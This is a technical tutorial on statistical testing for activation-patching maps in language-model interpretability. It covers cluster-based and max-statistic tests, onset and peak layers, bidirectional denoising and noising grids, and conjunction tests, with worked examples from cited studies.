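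Long runs within a column are weak evidence on a residual-stream map, because each block passes on most of what it received. A chance effect in block 4 will probably still be there in block 8. If the cells in a column were identical, clustering would gain nothing over the max-statistic test. An effect with a $t$ of 3.1 in all 11 blocks would then have a mass of 34 and fail, just as it would fail the single-cell threshold of 3.2. Clustering probably helps more on maps of attention or MLP outputs, where each block's own contribution is patched separately and neighbouring cells share less of their content.

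Keeping clusters within columns also makes the result easier to interpret. The largest mass in a column then depends only on the cells in that column, so the test has strong control over columns, under the same symmetry assumptions as before. A significant cluster at position 12 supports the claim that patching at "gave" has an effect in at least one block. If clusters can cross columns, a significant one may show only an effect somewhere within it, which the researcher already knew if the cluster includes position 15 after block 12.

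### Threshold-free cluster enhancement

Threshold-free cluster enhancement, which Smith and Nichols introduced in 2009, avoids choosing one cluster-forming threshold by using all of them. For positive effects, let $e_c(h)$ be the number of cells in the cluster that contains cell $c$ when the threshold is $h$. The cell's enhanced score is

$$\text{TFCE}(c) = \int_0^{t(c)} e_c(h)^{0.5}\, h^2 \, dh$$

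An isolated cell with a $t$ of 3 scores 9. A cell with the same $t$ in a run of four equal cells scores 18, and an isolated cell would need a $t$ of about 3.8 to score that high. The researcher then compares each score with the largest enhanced score on each sign-flipped map.

*GLOW* (Higger, 2026) gives 0.5 and 2 as the standard exponents for three-dimensional brain images. Patching maps have no standard exponents, so researchers using the method must choose them instead of choosing a threshold. The method gives each cell its own p-value, but a cell's score also depends on its neighbours, so a cell can be significant without having an effect of its own.

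### The edges of a cluster

The test compares the mass of the whole cluster at "gave" with chance. It doesn't test the cluster's boundaries, so it doesn't support reporting an effect that lasts from block 5 to block 9. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* explains that the test doesn't control the false-alarm rate for individual time points or sensors. Sassenhagen and Draschkow warned brain researchers about this in 2019, but Knieper, Müller-Voggel and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis*, note that researchers often still interpret clusters as precise locations.

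The edges also depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as the cluster-forming threshold and the number of prompt pairs. Raising the threshold from 2.09 to 2.6 shrinks the cluster at "gave" to blocks 6 to 8. Suppose block 4 has a $t$ of 1.5 and so falls outside the cluster. With 80 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, its $t$ would be 3, and the cluster would start one block earlier. A researcher with more data will therefore tend to find earlier onsets in the same network.

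*Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* recommends reporting that two conditions differ significantly, and advises against reporting a significant cluster in a particular area between two time points. In the running example, this means reporting that patching at "gave" changes the output, and giving the blocks in the cluster as a description of the map. *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations* similarly treats its cluster results as complementary evidence for extended effects, without claiming a precise onset or location.

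### Regions built from the same data

Higger's GLOW builds a hierarchy of nested regions from a set of brain images. It starts with single voxels (small units of volume) and repeatedly merges the neighbouring regions that vary most similarly with the quantity under study, such as age. It then applies a max-statistic permutation test to all the regions. GLOW rebuilds the hierarchy for every permuted data set, so that merging can produce striking regions in the permuted data just as it can in the original data.

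On data with no effect, this worked as intended. GLOW reported at least one region in 4.8% of 1,000 runs with real brain scans and 5.1% of 1,000 runs with white noise, in which every voxel is independent. Higger then planted an effect and counted the trials in which GLOW reported a region that contained none of it. On white noise, this count rose with the strength of the effect, to as many as 25 of 50 trials. GLOW therefore has weak control of the family-wise error rate, but on white noise it doesn't have strong control. A strong effect changes which regions the method builds, so the null regions don't behave as they would without the effect, and subset pivotality fails.

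The failure was much less clear on the brain scans, where the count never exceeded 5 of 50 and could be consistent with a 5% error rate. Simpler cluster methods did better on white noise, though not perfectly. Cluster-extent thresholding, which scores clusters by size, did not produce false regions more often as the effect grew. Threshold-free cluster enhancement exceeded the 5% rate in one setting, with 6 to 9 false results in 50 trials at each of the six strongest effects.

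Grouping attention heads whose patching effects rise and fall together across prompts, and then testing the groups on those prompts, carries the same risk. A residual-stream map is smooth, so it resembles the brain scans more than white noise, but that is a weak reason to rely on the test. It is safer to form the groups on one set of prompt pairs and test them on another. Without fresh pairs, Higger's advice applies: an additional region reported next to an obvious effect deserves less confidence than its p-value alone would justify.

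### Onset layers

An onset claim names the first layer at which an effect appears. As a safeguard, researchers often require several consecutive layers to exceed a threshold, reasoning that a single layer might pass by chance but three in a row would not. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *One Mistake, Three Layers* and found that it fails when neighbouring layers are correlated. They studied probes rather than patches, training a simple classifier on each of the 48 blocks of Boltz-1 to identify which parts of a protein line a binding pocket. Boltz-1 is a model that predicts how proteins and smaller molecules fit together.

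They shuffled the pocket labels within each protein and retrained the classifiers 100 times to find out what chance would produce. They used the same shuffle at every layer, for the same reason that a prompt pair gets the same sign in every cell of a flipped patching map. This gave 100 null curves with realistic correlation between layers. They then tested each null curve against thresholds computed from the other 99 and counted how often the rule detected an onset. The ranges below cover four groups of proteins, and the last column shows roughly what 48 independent layers would give.

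| Consecutive layers required | Null curves with an onset | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

Correlation between layers makes a false alarm in at least one layer less likely but makes long runs of false alarms far more likely. The three-layer rule's false-alarm rate on these curves was two to three times the intended 5%, although the rule looks very safe if the layers are assumed to be independent. The five-layer rule's rate was close to 5%, and with only 100 curves per group, the remaining differences could be due to chance.

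In a simulation with 65 layers, a weak signal starting at layer 20, and a noise correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, the three-layer rule placed the onset at layer 1. The five-layer rule correctly placed it at layer 20, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a bootstrap interval from layer 0 to layer 22.

The same calibration would work for patching effects. The researcher flips the signs of whole prompt pairs, applies the onset rule to each flipped curve, and requires enough consecutive blocks to keep false onsets at 5%. The run length of five applies only to the data in that study. In a 12-block model, five blocks are nearly half the network, and a real effect confined to the last three or four blocks could never meet a five-block requirement.

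A five-layer rule calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate on null curves can still report an onset too early around 10% of the time when there is a strong effect. If the effect starts at layer 20, layers 20 to 23 pass because of it, so the rule reports an onset one layer early whenever layer 19 passes by chance.

A max-statistic test offers a simpler guarantee. If the first significant cell at position 15 is in block 7, the researcher can say that the effect is present by block 7, because strong control limits the chance of any false positive before the true onset to 5%. The result doesn't show that the effect is absent from block 6, where the test may have lacked power.

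Comparing onsets between two tasks is risky for the same reason. As Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out, a weaker signal crosses a fixed threshold later even if it starts at the same layer. They simulated pairs of data sets that differed only in signal strength to measure the delay this could cause, and they accept a timing difference only if it exceeds that delay. They also cite Rousselet (2025), who found in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* that taking the first point above a threshold as the onset gives biased estimates. Rousselet recommends change-point detection, which looks for where a curve's level shifts.

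In the real protein data, the onset layer was uninformative because the classifiers beat the threshold at all 48 blocks in all four groups, so every onset was the first block. A residual-stream map would have the same problem at the changed name, where the effect is usually present from the start. As a fallback, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned to report the layer at which the score reached 90% of its total gain over the first layer. This was layer 14, 15, 17 or 22, depending on the group. They give no intervals for these depths, which also depend on the height of the observed peak and therefore on any noise in it.

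### Peak layers

A researcher who finds that block 8 is significant and block 9 is not may conclude that the effect peaks at block 8. Suppose the mean effects are 0.6 and 0.5 logits, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 over 20 pairs. The $t$ values, 2.24 and 1.86, fall on either side of the single-test threshold of 2.09. As with a real patch and its control, the researcher has to test the difference within each pair:

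$$g_i = d_i(8) - d_i(9)$$

The result depends on the correlation $r$ between the two blocks' effects, because the standard deviation of $g_i$ is $1.2\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $r = 0.95$, the $t$ of the difference is 1.2, and the data don't show which block has the larger effect. With $r = 0.99$, $t$ is 2.6, which is good evidence that block 8 has the larger effect if the researcher chose the two blocks in advance. Neighbouring blocks in the residual stream share most of their variation across prompts, and subtraction removes this shared variation, so a paired contrast can detect differences that look too small to detect from the separate error bars. If the researcher chose the blocks by looking at the map, the family is all 66 pairs of blocks, and the max-statistic test can cover them all.

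Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, report paired contrasts between layers for a form of activation patching. They studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, answered correctly in their original form but incorrectly when rewritten. For 72 of these failures, they moved the last token's vector part of the way toward its value on the original question. They measured the change in margin, the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

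Replacing the whole vector would have made the layers hard to compare. Of the six layers tested, the original and rewritten vectors were closest together at layer 40 in all 72 cases, so a full patch would have moved the vector farther in the later layers. Hu and colleagues used a step of the same length everywhere:

$$v_\ell = 0.5\, D_{\min} \frac{c_\ell}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the difference between the original and rewritten vectors at layer $\ell$, and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest length of that difference over the six layers. The effect of a full patch depends partly on how far apart the two vectors are, while a patch with matched step lengths measures how strongly the output responds to a step of fixed length along $c_\ell$.

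| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in margin | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

Layer 54 exceeded layer 52 by 0.196 (95% interval 0.143 to 0.258), a difference that would survive correction for all 15 pairs of layers. Its advantage over layer 56 is tentative. That difference was 0.049 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.096), which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03 and would not survive the same correction. The case for layer 54 is stronger because Hu and colleagues did not pick it from these results. An earlier analysis that predicted which rewrites would fail had already pointed to it, although that analysis used the same benchmark. The experiment skipped layers 53 and 55 and stopped at 56, so the true peak could be at a layer it didn't test.

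Hu and colleagues describe the step from layer 52 to layer 54 as the largest increase between adjacent tested layers. It is the largest in the observed averages, but the increase from layer 48 to layer 50 was 0.117. Showing that the first increase is larger would require a contrast between the two increases, just as showing that two layers differ requires a contrast between the layers.

### A set of plausible peaks

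When neighbouring layers have similar effects, reporting a set of plausible peak layers is more accurate than reporting a single one. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* uses a bootstrap to put confidence intervals on the times when brain signals peaked, and the same method works for layers. The researcher draws sampling units at random with replacement, averages their effects in each layer, records which layer has the largest average, and repeats this thousands of times. If block 8 is highest in 52% of resamples, block 7 in 27%, block 9 in 14% and block 10 in 4%, the smallest set that covers at least 95% is blocks 7 to 10.

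This set is easy to compute and explain, but it isn't guaranteed to include the true peak 95% of the time. Every resample comes from the same data, so the layer that happened to come out highest in that data has an advantage in all of them.

A set based on contrasts is better justified. For each layer, the researcher uses a one-sided max-statistic test on the paired differences to check whether any other layer has a larger mean effect. The set contains every layer for which the test finds no other layer with a significantly larger effect. It needs no further correction for the number of layers tested, because the set misses the true peak only if the test wrongly rejects that one layer. This happens at most 5% of the time if the test's assumptions hold. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, layer 54 would certainly be in the set and layer 56 would be borderline.

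### The height of the peak

The largest estimated effect on a map tends to overstate the true effect in that cell, because a cell is more likely to have the largest estimate if chance has raised it. Suppose all 12 blocks at position 15 had the same true effect of 0.5 logits, each measured with a standard error of 0.27. If the errors were independent, the largest of the 12 estimates would average about 0.94, nearly twice the true value. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, it would average about 0.64. Correlation reduces the bias because the estimates then rise and fall together, so they differ less from one another.

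Rahimimovassagh and colleagues give this inflation as one reason for studying onsets instead of peaks. Correcting the p-value for the number of cells doesn't remove the inflation, because the estimate stays the same. The inflation is worst when the cells have similar true effects and few units support each estimate, and it is negligible when one cell has a much larger effect than the rest. To report the size of the effect at the peak, a researcher can choose the layer using one set of prompt pairs and measure the effect at that layer on fresh ones.

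## One-way and bidirectional grids

A one-way grid contains patches in one direction, usually denoising. A bidirectional grid adds a second map, made by noising, over the same cells and prompt pairs. In the running example, this raises the number of patched runs at the 122 live cells from 2,440 to 4,880. The second map can reveal components that the first one misses. It also lets a researcher make several claims about each cell, and each claim needs its own test.

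### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit of three components to explain why the directions differ. A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. Suppose A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, C turns on only if A and B are both on, while in an OR circuit it turns on if at least one of them is on.

| Run | A | B | Output of AND circuit | Output of OR circuit |
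|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | on | on | on | on |
| Corrupted | off | off | off | off |
| Denoising A | on | off | off (no effect) | on (restored) |
| Noising A | off | on | off (broken) | on (no effect) |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C has an effect in both directions. A denoising grid of the AND circuit would therefore show only C, and so would a noising grid of the OR circuit. A researcher who ran only that grid for either circuit would wrongly conclude that A and B are not involved.

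This asymmetry arises only if both inputs differ between the runs. If B were on in both runs of the AND circuit, denoising A would restore the output and noising A would break it. In the running example, only one name differs between the prompts, but attention can copy information about that name to several places, which then act as separate inputs to later blocks. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that an attention head that depends on an earlier head can act like part of an AND, and that redundant backup heads can act like an OR.

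### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. An activation can pass either test without passing the other.

Their second example is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron computes an AND and needs both the copied "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace".

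The neuron is sufficient because its clean value reflects everything that happened before it. For the same reason, the cell at position 15 after block 12 in the running example is sufficient whatever the model computed there. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore take a successful denoising patch as evidence of a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes. They take a successful noising patch as evidence that the patched component belongs to the circuit.

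"Sufficient" here assumes that the corrupted run supplies everything else, including the grammar and setting that the two prompts share. "Necessary" is just as conditional. A noising patch with no effect doesn't show that a component contributes nothing, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution. If a component contributes 1 logit and the effect has a standard deviation of 1.2 over 20 pairs, the expected $t$ is 3.7 without compensation and 1.1 with 70% compensation.

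Some heads also push consistently against the right answer, so noising them improves performance. Effects vary in size, whereas sufficiency and necessity sound like yes-or-no properties, so a patch that recovers 40% of the behaviour is best described by that number.

### Exchanging clean and corrupted

Copying an activation from the Mary sentence into the Anna sentence is denoising if we call the Mary sentence clean, and noising if we call the Anna sentence clean. Switching which sentence we call clean swaps the names of the bidirectional grid's two maps but doesn't change the runs it contains.

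The labels AND and OR also depend on which answer is being explained. If the model answers "Mary" only when A and B both carry "Mary", then "Anna" in either one is enough to prevent that answer. An AND circuit for "Mary" is therefore an OR circuit for "Anna", and a component that is necessary for one answer is sufficient for the other. The labels have a fixed meaning only when one prompt produces the behaviour and the other doesn't, as with "Nobel Peace" and random words.

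In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied sentence pairs in which neither sentence is naturally the clean one. Each pair used an ambiguous word in two senses, such as a bank for money and the bank of a river. At every layer of three models, they exchanged one vector between the two sentences, A and B, and measured the share of the patched model's ten most likely next tokens that matched the donor's. The table gives averages for words with unrelated meanings, first for patches from A into B, then for patches from B into A.

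| Model | Pairs | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74 | 0.28, 0.34 | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.95, 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86 | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues take the similarity of the two directions as a sign that the late layers encode the word's sense. But when the labels A and B are arbitrary, the two averages can be similar even if individual pairs are asymmetric. Suppose the overlap is 1.0 from A to B and 0.5 from B to A in half the pairs, and the reverse in the rest. Both averages are then 0.75, although every pair is strongly asymmetric. A test of asymmetry needs a rule that gives the labels a meaning, such as always calling the more common sense A.

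The late-layer overlap may also follow from the architecture. If the model's predictions come from the patched position, the vector there after the last block completely determines them, so the overlap has to reach 1 in both directions. The middle layers are more informative. By contrast, for one of the example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", patching at "bank" has no effect at any layer because the sentences differ only after that word.

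### Four claims and their tests

To compare the directions, a researcher has to measure both with the same output metric. In the running example this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Anna", whichever sentence is the recipient. For prompt pair $i$ and cell $c$, let $x_i(c)$ be the denoising effect, written $d_i(c)$ so far. The noising effect is

$$y_i(c) = LD_{\text{clean},i} - LD_{\text{noised},i}(c)$$

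Both are positive when the patch moves the output toward the donor's answer. A researcher can then make four different claims about a cell.

| Claim | Statistic | Hypotheses tested | Permutation of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect in at least one direction | Larger of the two absolute $t$ values | 244 | Reverse both signs |
| An effect in both directions | Smaller of the two $t$ values | 122 | Reverse both signs |
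| An effect on average | $t$ of $(x+y)/2$ | 122 | Reverse both signs |
| Unequal effects | $t$ of $x-y$ | 121 | Exchange $x$ and $y$ |

Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6 logits, and a cell is one input to a perfect AND circuit. Its denoising effect is 0 and its noising effect is 6, so the average is 3 and the difference (denoising minus noising) is −6. A study that requires an effect in both directions would leave out the inputs of every AND and OR circuit, and these may be the most interesting cells on the map.

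The test of unequal effects covers 121 cells. It excludes position 15 after block 12, where $x$ and $y$ both equal the full gap by construction, so their difference is zero.

Reversing signs and exchanging directions are permutations that test different hypotheses. Suppose a pair has a denoising effect of 5 logits and a noising effect of 1.

| | $x$ | $y$ | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
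| Original | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both signs reversed | −5 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Directions exchanged | 1 | 5 | 3 | −4 |

Reversing both signs turns the average from 3 into −3, so the average effect disappears over many random reversals. This shows what chance would give if the patches had no effect. Exchanging the directions reverses only the difference and leaves the average at 3, which shows what chance would give if the patches had an effect of any size but worked equally well in both directions. Exchanges can't detect an average effect, because every permuted map has the same averages as the original.

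Both permutations flip the sign of the difference, so they give the same null distribution for any statistic computed only from differences. The exchange describes the test better because it doesn't assume that the effects are zero. As with any sign-flip test, the differences must be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

The denoising and noising effects of a pair come from the same two prompts, so they are not independent. For example, a pair with a large gap between its clean and corrupted outputs tends to have large effects in both directions. In the sign-flip tests, each pair therefore gets one sign for all 244 of its effects. This extends the rule for a single map, where a pair has the same sign in every cell.

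Giving the two directions separate signs, or running a t test on 40 effects from 20 pairs, treats each pair as two observations. If the two effects in each pair were identical, the t test would give false positives in about 17% of the cells with no effect, instead of 5%.

The correlation also determines how much the second map adds to the precision of the average. If each direction has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the average for a pair has standard deviation

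$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If the correlation between the two directions is 0, running 20 pairs in both directions gives as precise an average as running 40 pairs in one. If it is near 1, the second direction adds almost no precision, and the researcher would do better to use those runs on new pairs. If it is negative, the second direction adds more precision than new pairs would.

### Requiring an effect in both directions

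A conjunction is the claim that a cell has an effect in both directions. Its null hypothesis is that at least one effect is absent, which covers three cases: no effect, an effect only in denoising, and an effect only in noising. A valid test must limit false positives in all three.

Testing each direction at a level of 0.224 is too lenient for concluding that a cell has both a noising and a denoising effect. If neither effect is real and the two tests are independent, both pass by chance about 5% of the time, because 0.224 × 0.224 is about 0.05. But suppose the cell is an input to an AND circuit, with a strong noising effect and no denoising effect. The noising test practically always passes, so a researcher wrongly concludes that both effects are real whenever the denoising test passes by chance, which happens 22% of the time.

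To be valid in every situation, the test has to require both directions to pass at 0.05. The false-positive rate is then at most 5% when one effect is real, and only 0.25% when neither is real and the tests are independent. Requiring both also lowers power. If each test independently detects a real effect 80% of the time, both will do so only 64% of the time.

Brain-imaging researchers have argued over the same choice. In 1999, Friston and colleagues described a conjunction test that takes the smallest of several statistics and compares it with what chance would give if none of the effects were real. Nichols, Brett and colleagues objected in *Valid conjunction inference with the minimum statistic* (2005) that passing this test shows only that at least one effect is real. Researchers were taking it to show that all of them were. They recommended requiring every effect to pass at the full significance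 level.

Friston, Penny and Glaser replied in *Conjunction revisited* (2005). They accepted that the older test doesn't control false positives for the claim that all the effects are real. But they called the replacement very conservative and argued that researchers seldom need so strong a claim. When several comparisons test for the same thing, they considered it enough to show that at least one effect is real.

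A researcher who calls a cell in a patching grid both sufficient and necessary is making two claims, and needs the stricter test that Nichols and colleagues recommend. If the claim is only that the cell matters, the researcher can test for an effect in at least one direction, or for an average effect across both, and will usually have more power.

Suppose a researcher computes one max-statistic threshold for the whole denoising map and another for the whole noising map, each controlling the FWER at 0.05, and marks the cells that pass in both. A false conjunction requires a false positive in at least one map. Each map has a false positive at most 5% of the time, so the FWER for conjunctions is at most 10%.

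The error rate can come close to this bound. Suppose half of the 122 cells have a strong effect only in denoising and the other half only in noising. Any false positive in one map then becomes a false conjunction, because the same cell passes in the other map. If chance raises and lowers all the cells of a map together, but acts independently on the two maps, at least one map has a false positive in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of experiments.

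If the cells vary independently instead, the error rate is only about 5%. Each map's threshold allows for 122 chances of a false positive, but only 61 of its cells have no effect, so each map has a false positive about 2.5% of the time. The step-down version of the test lowers the threshold once it has marked the cells with real effects, so its error rate is about 9.75% regardless of how the cells are correlated.

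Taking a single maximum over both maps restores the 5% limit. The researcher reverses the signs of whole pairs, records the largest statistic among all 244 effects, and requires a cell to exceed the resulting threshold in both directions. At most 5% of experiments then have a false positive anywhere in the two maps, so at most 5% have a false conjunction. If all the cells at each position were identical and the two maps were independent, the threshold for 20 pairs would rise from a $t$ of about 3.2 to about 3.5.

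Bonferroni doesn't need this doubling. The larger of a cell's two p-values is a valid p-value for its conjunction, so the researcher can compare it with 0.05/122. At that threshold, a cell needs a $t$ of about 4.3 in both directions to pass. The researcher can also apply Holm's procedure to the larger p-values. When cells are highly correlated, the single maximum is still more powerful.

Whatever the threshold, both effects must also point toward the donor's answer. If two large effects have opposite signs, the output moved toward the same name in both patching directions, whereas transferred information would move it toward the donor's answer each time.

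### Cancelling a disturbance common to both patches

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, which may disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with the information in the patch. Suppose the patch transfers information worth $e$ logits, and also shifts the output toward "Mary" by $b$ logits, whichever sentence is the recipient. With the fixed metric, denoising changes the output by $e + b$ and noising changes it by $-e + b$. Half the difference between the two changes is

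$$\frac{(e+b) - (-e+b)}{2} = e$$

so the disturbance cancels. Half their sum is $b$, the disturbance alone. If a patch carries no information but always shifts the output 0.8 logits toward "Mary", a denoising grid shows an effect of 0.8, while half the difference is zero.

Because $y$ is the change from noising with its sign reversed, half the difference between the two changes equals the average of $x$ and $y$. The test for an average effect therefore already removes this kind of disturbance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the same calculation for steering, which adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing the activation. The effect of a direction is half the difference between the changes produced by a positive and a negative step along it.

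*Represented but Ignored*, the study of tone of voice in audio-language models, shows how much this can matter. It patched activations at one late layer between recordings with matched or nearly matched words but different tones, and measured the change in the log-odds of the two possible answers. When the patch covered only the answer position, the effects in the two directions were nearly equal and opposite in all four models. The study also patched two of the models at every position. The table shows the results for Phi-4, with the last two columns calculated from the published averages.

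| Contrast | Positions patched | Toward first answer | Toward second answer | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | Answer only | +1.69 | −1.80 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Question or statement | All | +3.19 | +1.65 | 0.77 | 2.42 |
| Happy or sad | Answer only | +1.00 | −1.08 | 1.04 | −0.04 |
| Happy or sad | All | −0.10 | −2.89 | 1.40 | −1.50 |

Patching all positions moved the answer toward "question" even when the donor was a statement. The shift common to both directions was 2.42, about three times the part that depended on the donor. For happy and sad voices, a one-way grid from sad to happy would have shown no effect, even though patching all positions produced a larger difference between the two directions than patching the answer position alone.

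The study describes this loss of symmetry as expected when a patch replaces many states, but a complete replacement would have to be symmetric. If every vector after a layer came from the donor, the model would produce the donor's output, and the two effects would be equal and opposite for every pair. A likely explanation is that the recordings differed in length, so the patch left some of the recipient's vectors in place or put the donor's vectors in the wrong positions.

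Averaging the two directions doesn't remove every kind of damage. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that only destroys the model's preference between the names moves both to 0, so the effect is 3 in each direction. The cell passes the tests for an effect in either direction, in both directions and on average, even though the patch transferred no information. A bidirectional grid therefore still needs a control patch.

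### Interpreting unequal effects

As with neighbouring layers, evidence that the two directions differ must come from the paired differences $x - y$, and even a significant difference has several possible explanations.

One is an interaction between positions, as in the AND and OR circuits. Suppose that after block 7 only the differences at positions 5 and 15 affect the output. Denoising position 5 then produces the same state as noising position 15, because both give position 5 its clean vector and position 15 its corrupted one. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with both positions clean, −3 with both corrupted, −2 with only position 5 clean, and −1 with only position 15 clean.

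| Position | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The two denoising effects add up to 3 logits, but restoring both positions together gives 6. The missing 3 logits are the interaction, and they appear as the same difference at both positions. This difference is negative when the positions depend on each other, as in an AND, positive when they can replace each other, as in an OR, and zero when their effects add. The two asymmetric cells in this example are therefore a single finding, and counting them as two would overstate the evidence.

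In their study of temporal preference, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared noising and denoising in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, on the same 71 prompt pairs they used to rank its components. They subtracted denoising recovery from noising disruption and called the result the redundancy gap. The gap was positive for nearly every type of component in layers 20 to 23 and reached about 0.39 in the residual stream. They conclude that components such as the attention steps of layers 21 and 24 are more necessary than sufficient.

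The name is misleading, because redundant components would make noising less effective and the gap negative. An AND circuit produces a positive gap. The gap's sign also depends on which prompt counts as clean. Neither a short nor a long time horizon is naturally the corrupted one, and swapping the labels would change "more necessary than sufficient" to "more sufficient than necessary".

The direction of the asymmetry also changed with the method. A gradient-based approximation to patching, applied to the same kind of prompts, suggested that attention in layers 19 to 24 mainly helps recovery and causes much less disruption. Actual patching deserves more weight than the approximation, but a claim about a particular layer still needs a test of the paired differences. Testing the attention and MLP outputs of 36 layers would give a family of 72 tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report high variation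 between pairs in layers 20 to 25, so a large average gap there might be less certain than it looks.

Unequal effects can also come from how a researcher measures the output. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. They trained a probe on 9,216 neurons, their term for the numbers that BERT, an encoder model, computes at one token over its 12 layers. They then selected between 53 and 92 of these neurons, replaced their values with those from a text of the other class, and counted how often the probe's classification changed.

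| Donor and recipient | Verdicts changed | Compared with random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| AI text into human text | 1.07–8.15% | 10–16 times as many |
| Human text into AI text | 0.65–5.74% | 7–12 times as many |

The comparison with random sets is good evidence that the probe relies on the selected neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald explain the lower rates in the second row by redundancy, since thousands of unpatched neurons still carry signs of AI writing. But redundancy can't explain the difference between the rows, because the patched numbers go directly into a linear probe. If the probe gives neuron $j$ the weight $w_j$, and $a$ and $h$ are the values for an AI text and a human text, patching the set $S$ shifts the score by

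$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j (a_j - h_j)$$

in one direction and by exactly the same amount in the other, with the opposite sign. A linear sum has no AND or OR circuits. Redundancy helps explain why both rates are low, but the difference between them must come from how far the human and AI texts lie from the probe's threshold. Measuring the change in score instead of the change in verdict would have shown equal effects in both directions.

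Laubrock had to account for a similar problem because the study's measure has a maximum. The study compared how well pretrained language models and their fine-tuned versions could judge, for example, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It measured this ability with $d'$, which is higher when the model's answers separate the two kinds of text better. With 100 pairs of statements, $d'$ cannot exceed 3.64. If one version is already at the maximum, patches into it can't show an improvement, and slight damage may not show either. Laubrock points out that shares of the transferred effect are compressed in such cases.

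Laubrock's patching experiments keep the prompt fixed and use two checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training, as donor and recipient. Within one model, denoising a set of positions after some layer gives the same state, and therefore the same output, as noising all the other positions. Between checkpoints, the state is still the same, but different weights process it afterwards because the later layers always belong to the recipient. Unequal effects in the two directions may therefore reflect differences between the checkpoints' later layers rather than an interaction between positions.

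Fine-tuning had made two models worse at judging authorship, and the exchanges located a change in how these models answer. From the middle layers on, exchanging the states at positions after the text transferred this change, but exchanging the text's own states did not. Below the middle layers, the text's states contributed in one of the two models.

Fine-tuning had improved the answers for negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". By the middle layers, this improvement was also located at the positions after the statement. In earlier layers, positions within the statement contributed too, strongly in one of the four models tested.

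Because $d'$ describes a whole set of answers, these experiments have no per-prompt effects to reverse or exchange. Laubrock estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related texts. The main Holm correction covers 18 comparisons between the answers of pretrained and fully trained models, but not the patching sweeps. A sweep over 12 layers and six sets of positions would have 72 cells for each direction, so identifying the exact layer at which the change moves from the text to the later positions would require a separate correction.

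## What a significant cell does not establish

If the cell at position 12 ("gave") after block 7 passes a corrected test on fresh prompt pairs, that is good evidence that the patch changes the output on average. It doesn't show that the model computes the answer there, although researchers often conclude this. An untrained network might show the same effect, for example, or the patching code might contain a bug.

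### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some places in its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because a standard analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on an untrained BERT model with random weights. The experiment correlated the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some cells in the resulting map were significant at the 0.05 level. The correlations were weak, and a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction should remove them, according to the paper.

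Correction doesn't rule out results that are far stronger than chance but no stronger than a random network would give. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much more accurately than chance. Yet no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The input words already carry much of the information, and enough of it survives a pass through random layers for a probe to find it.

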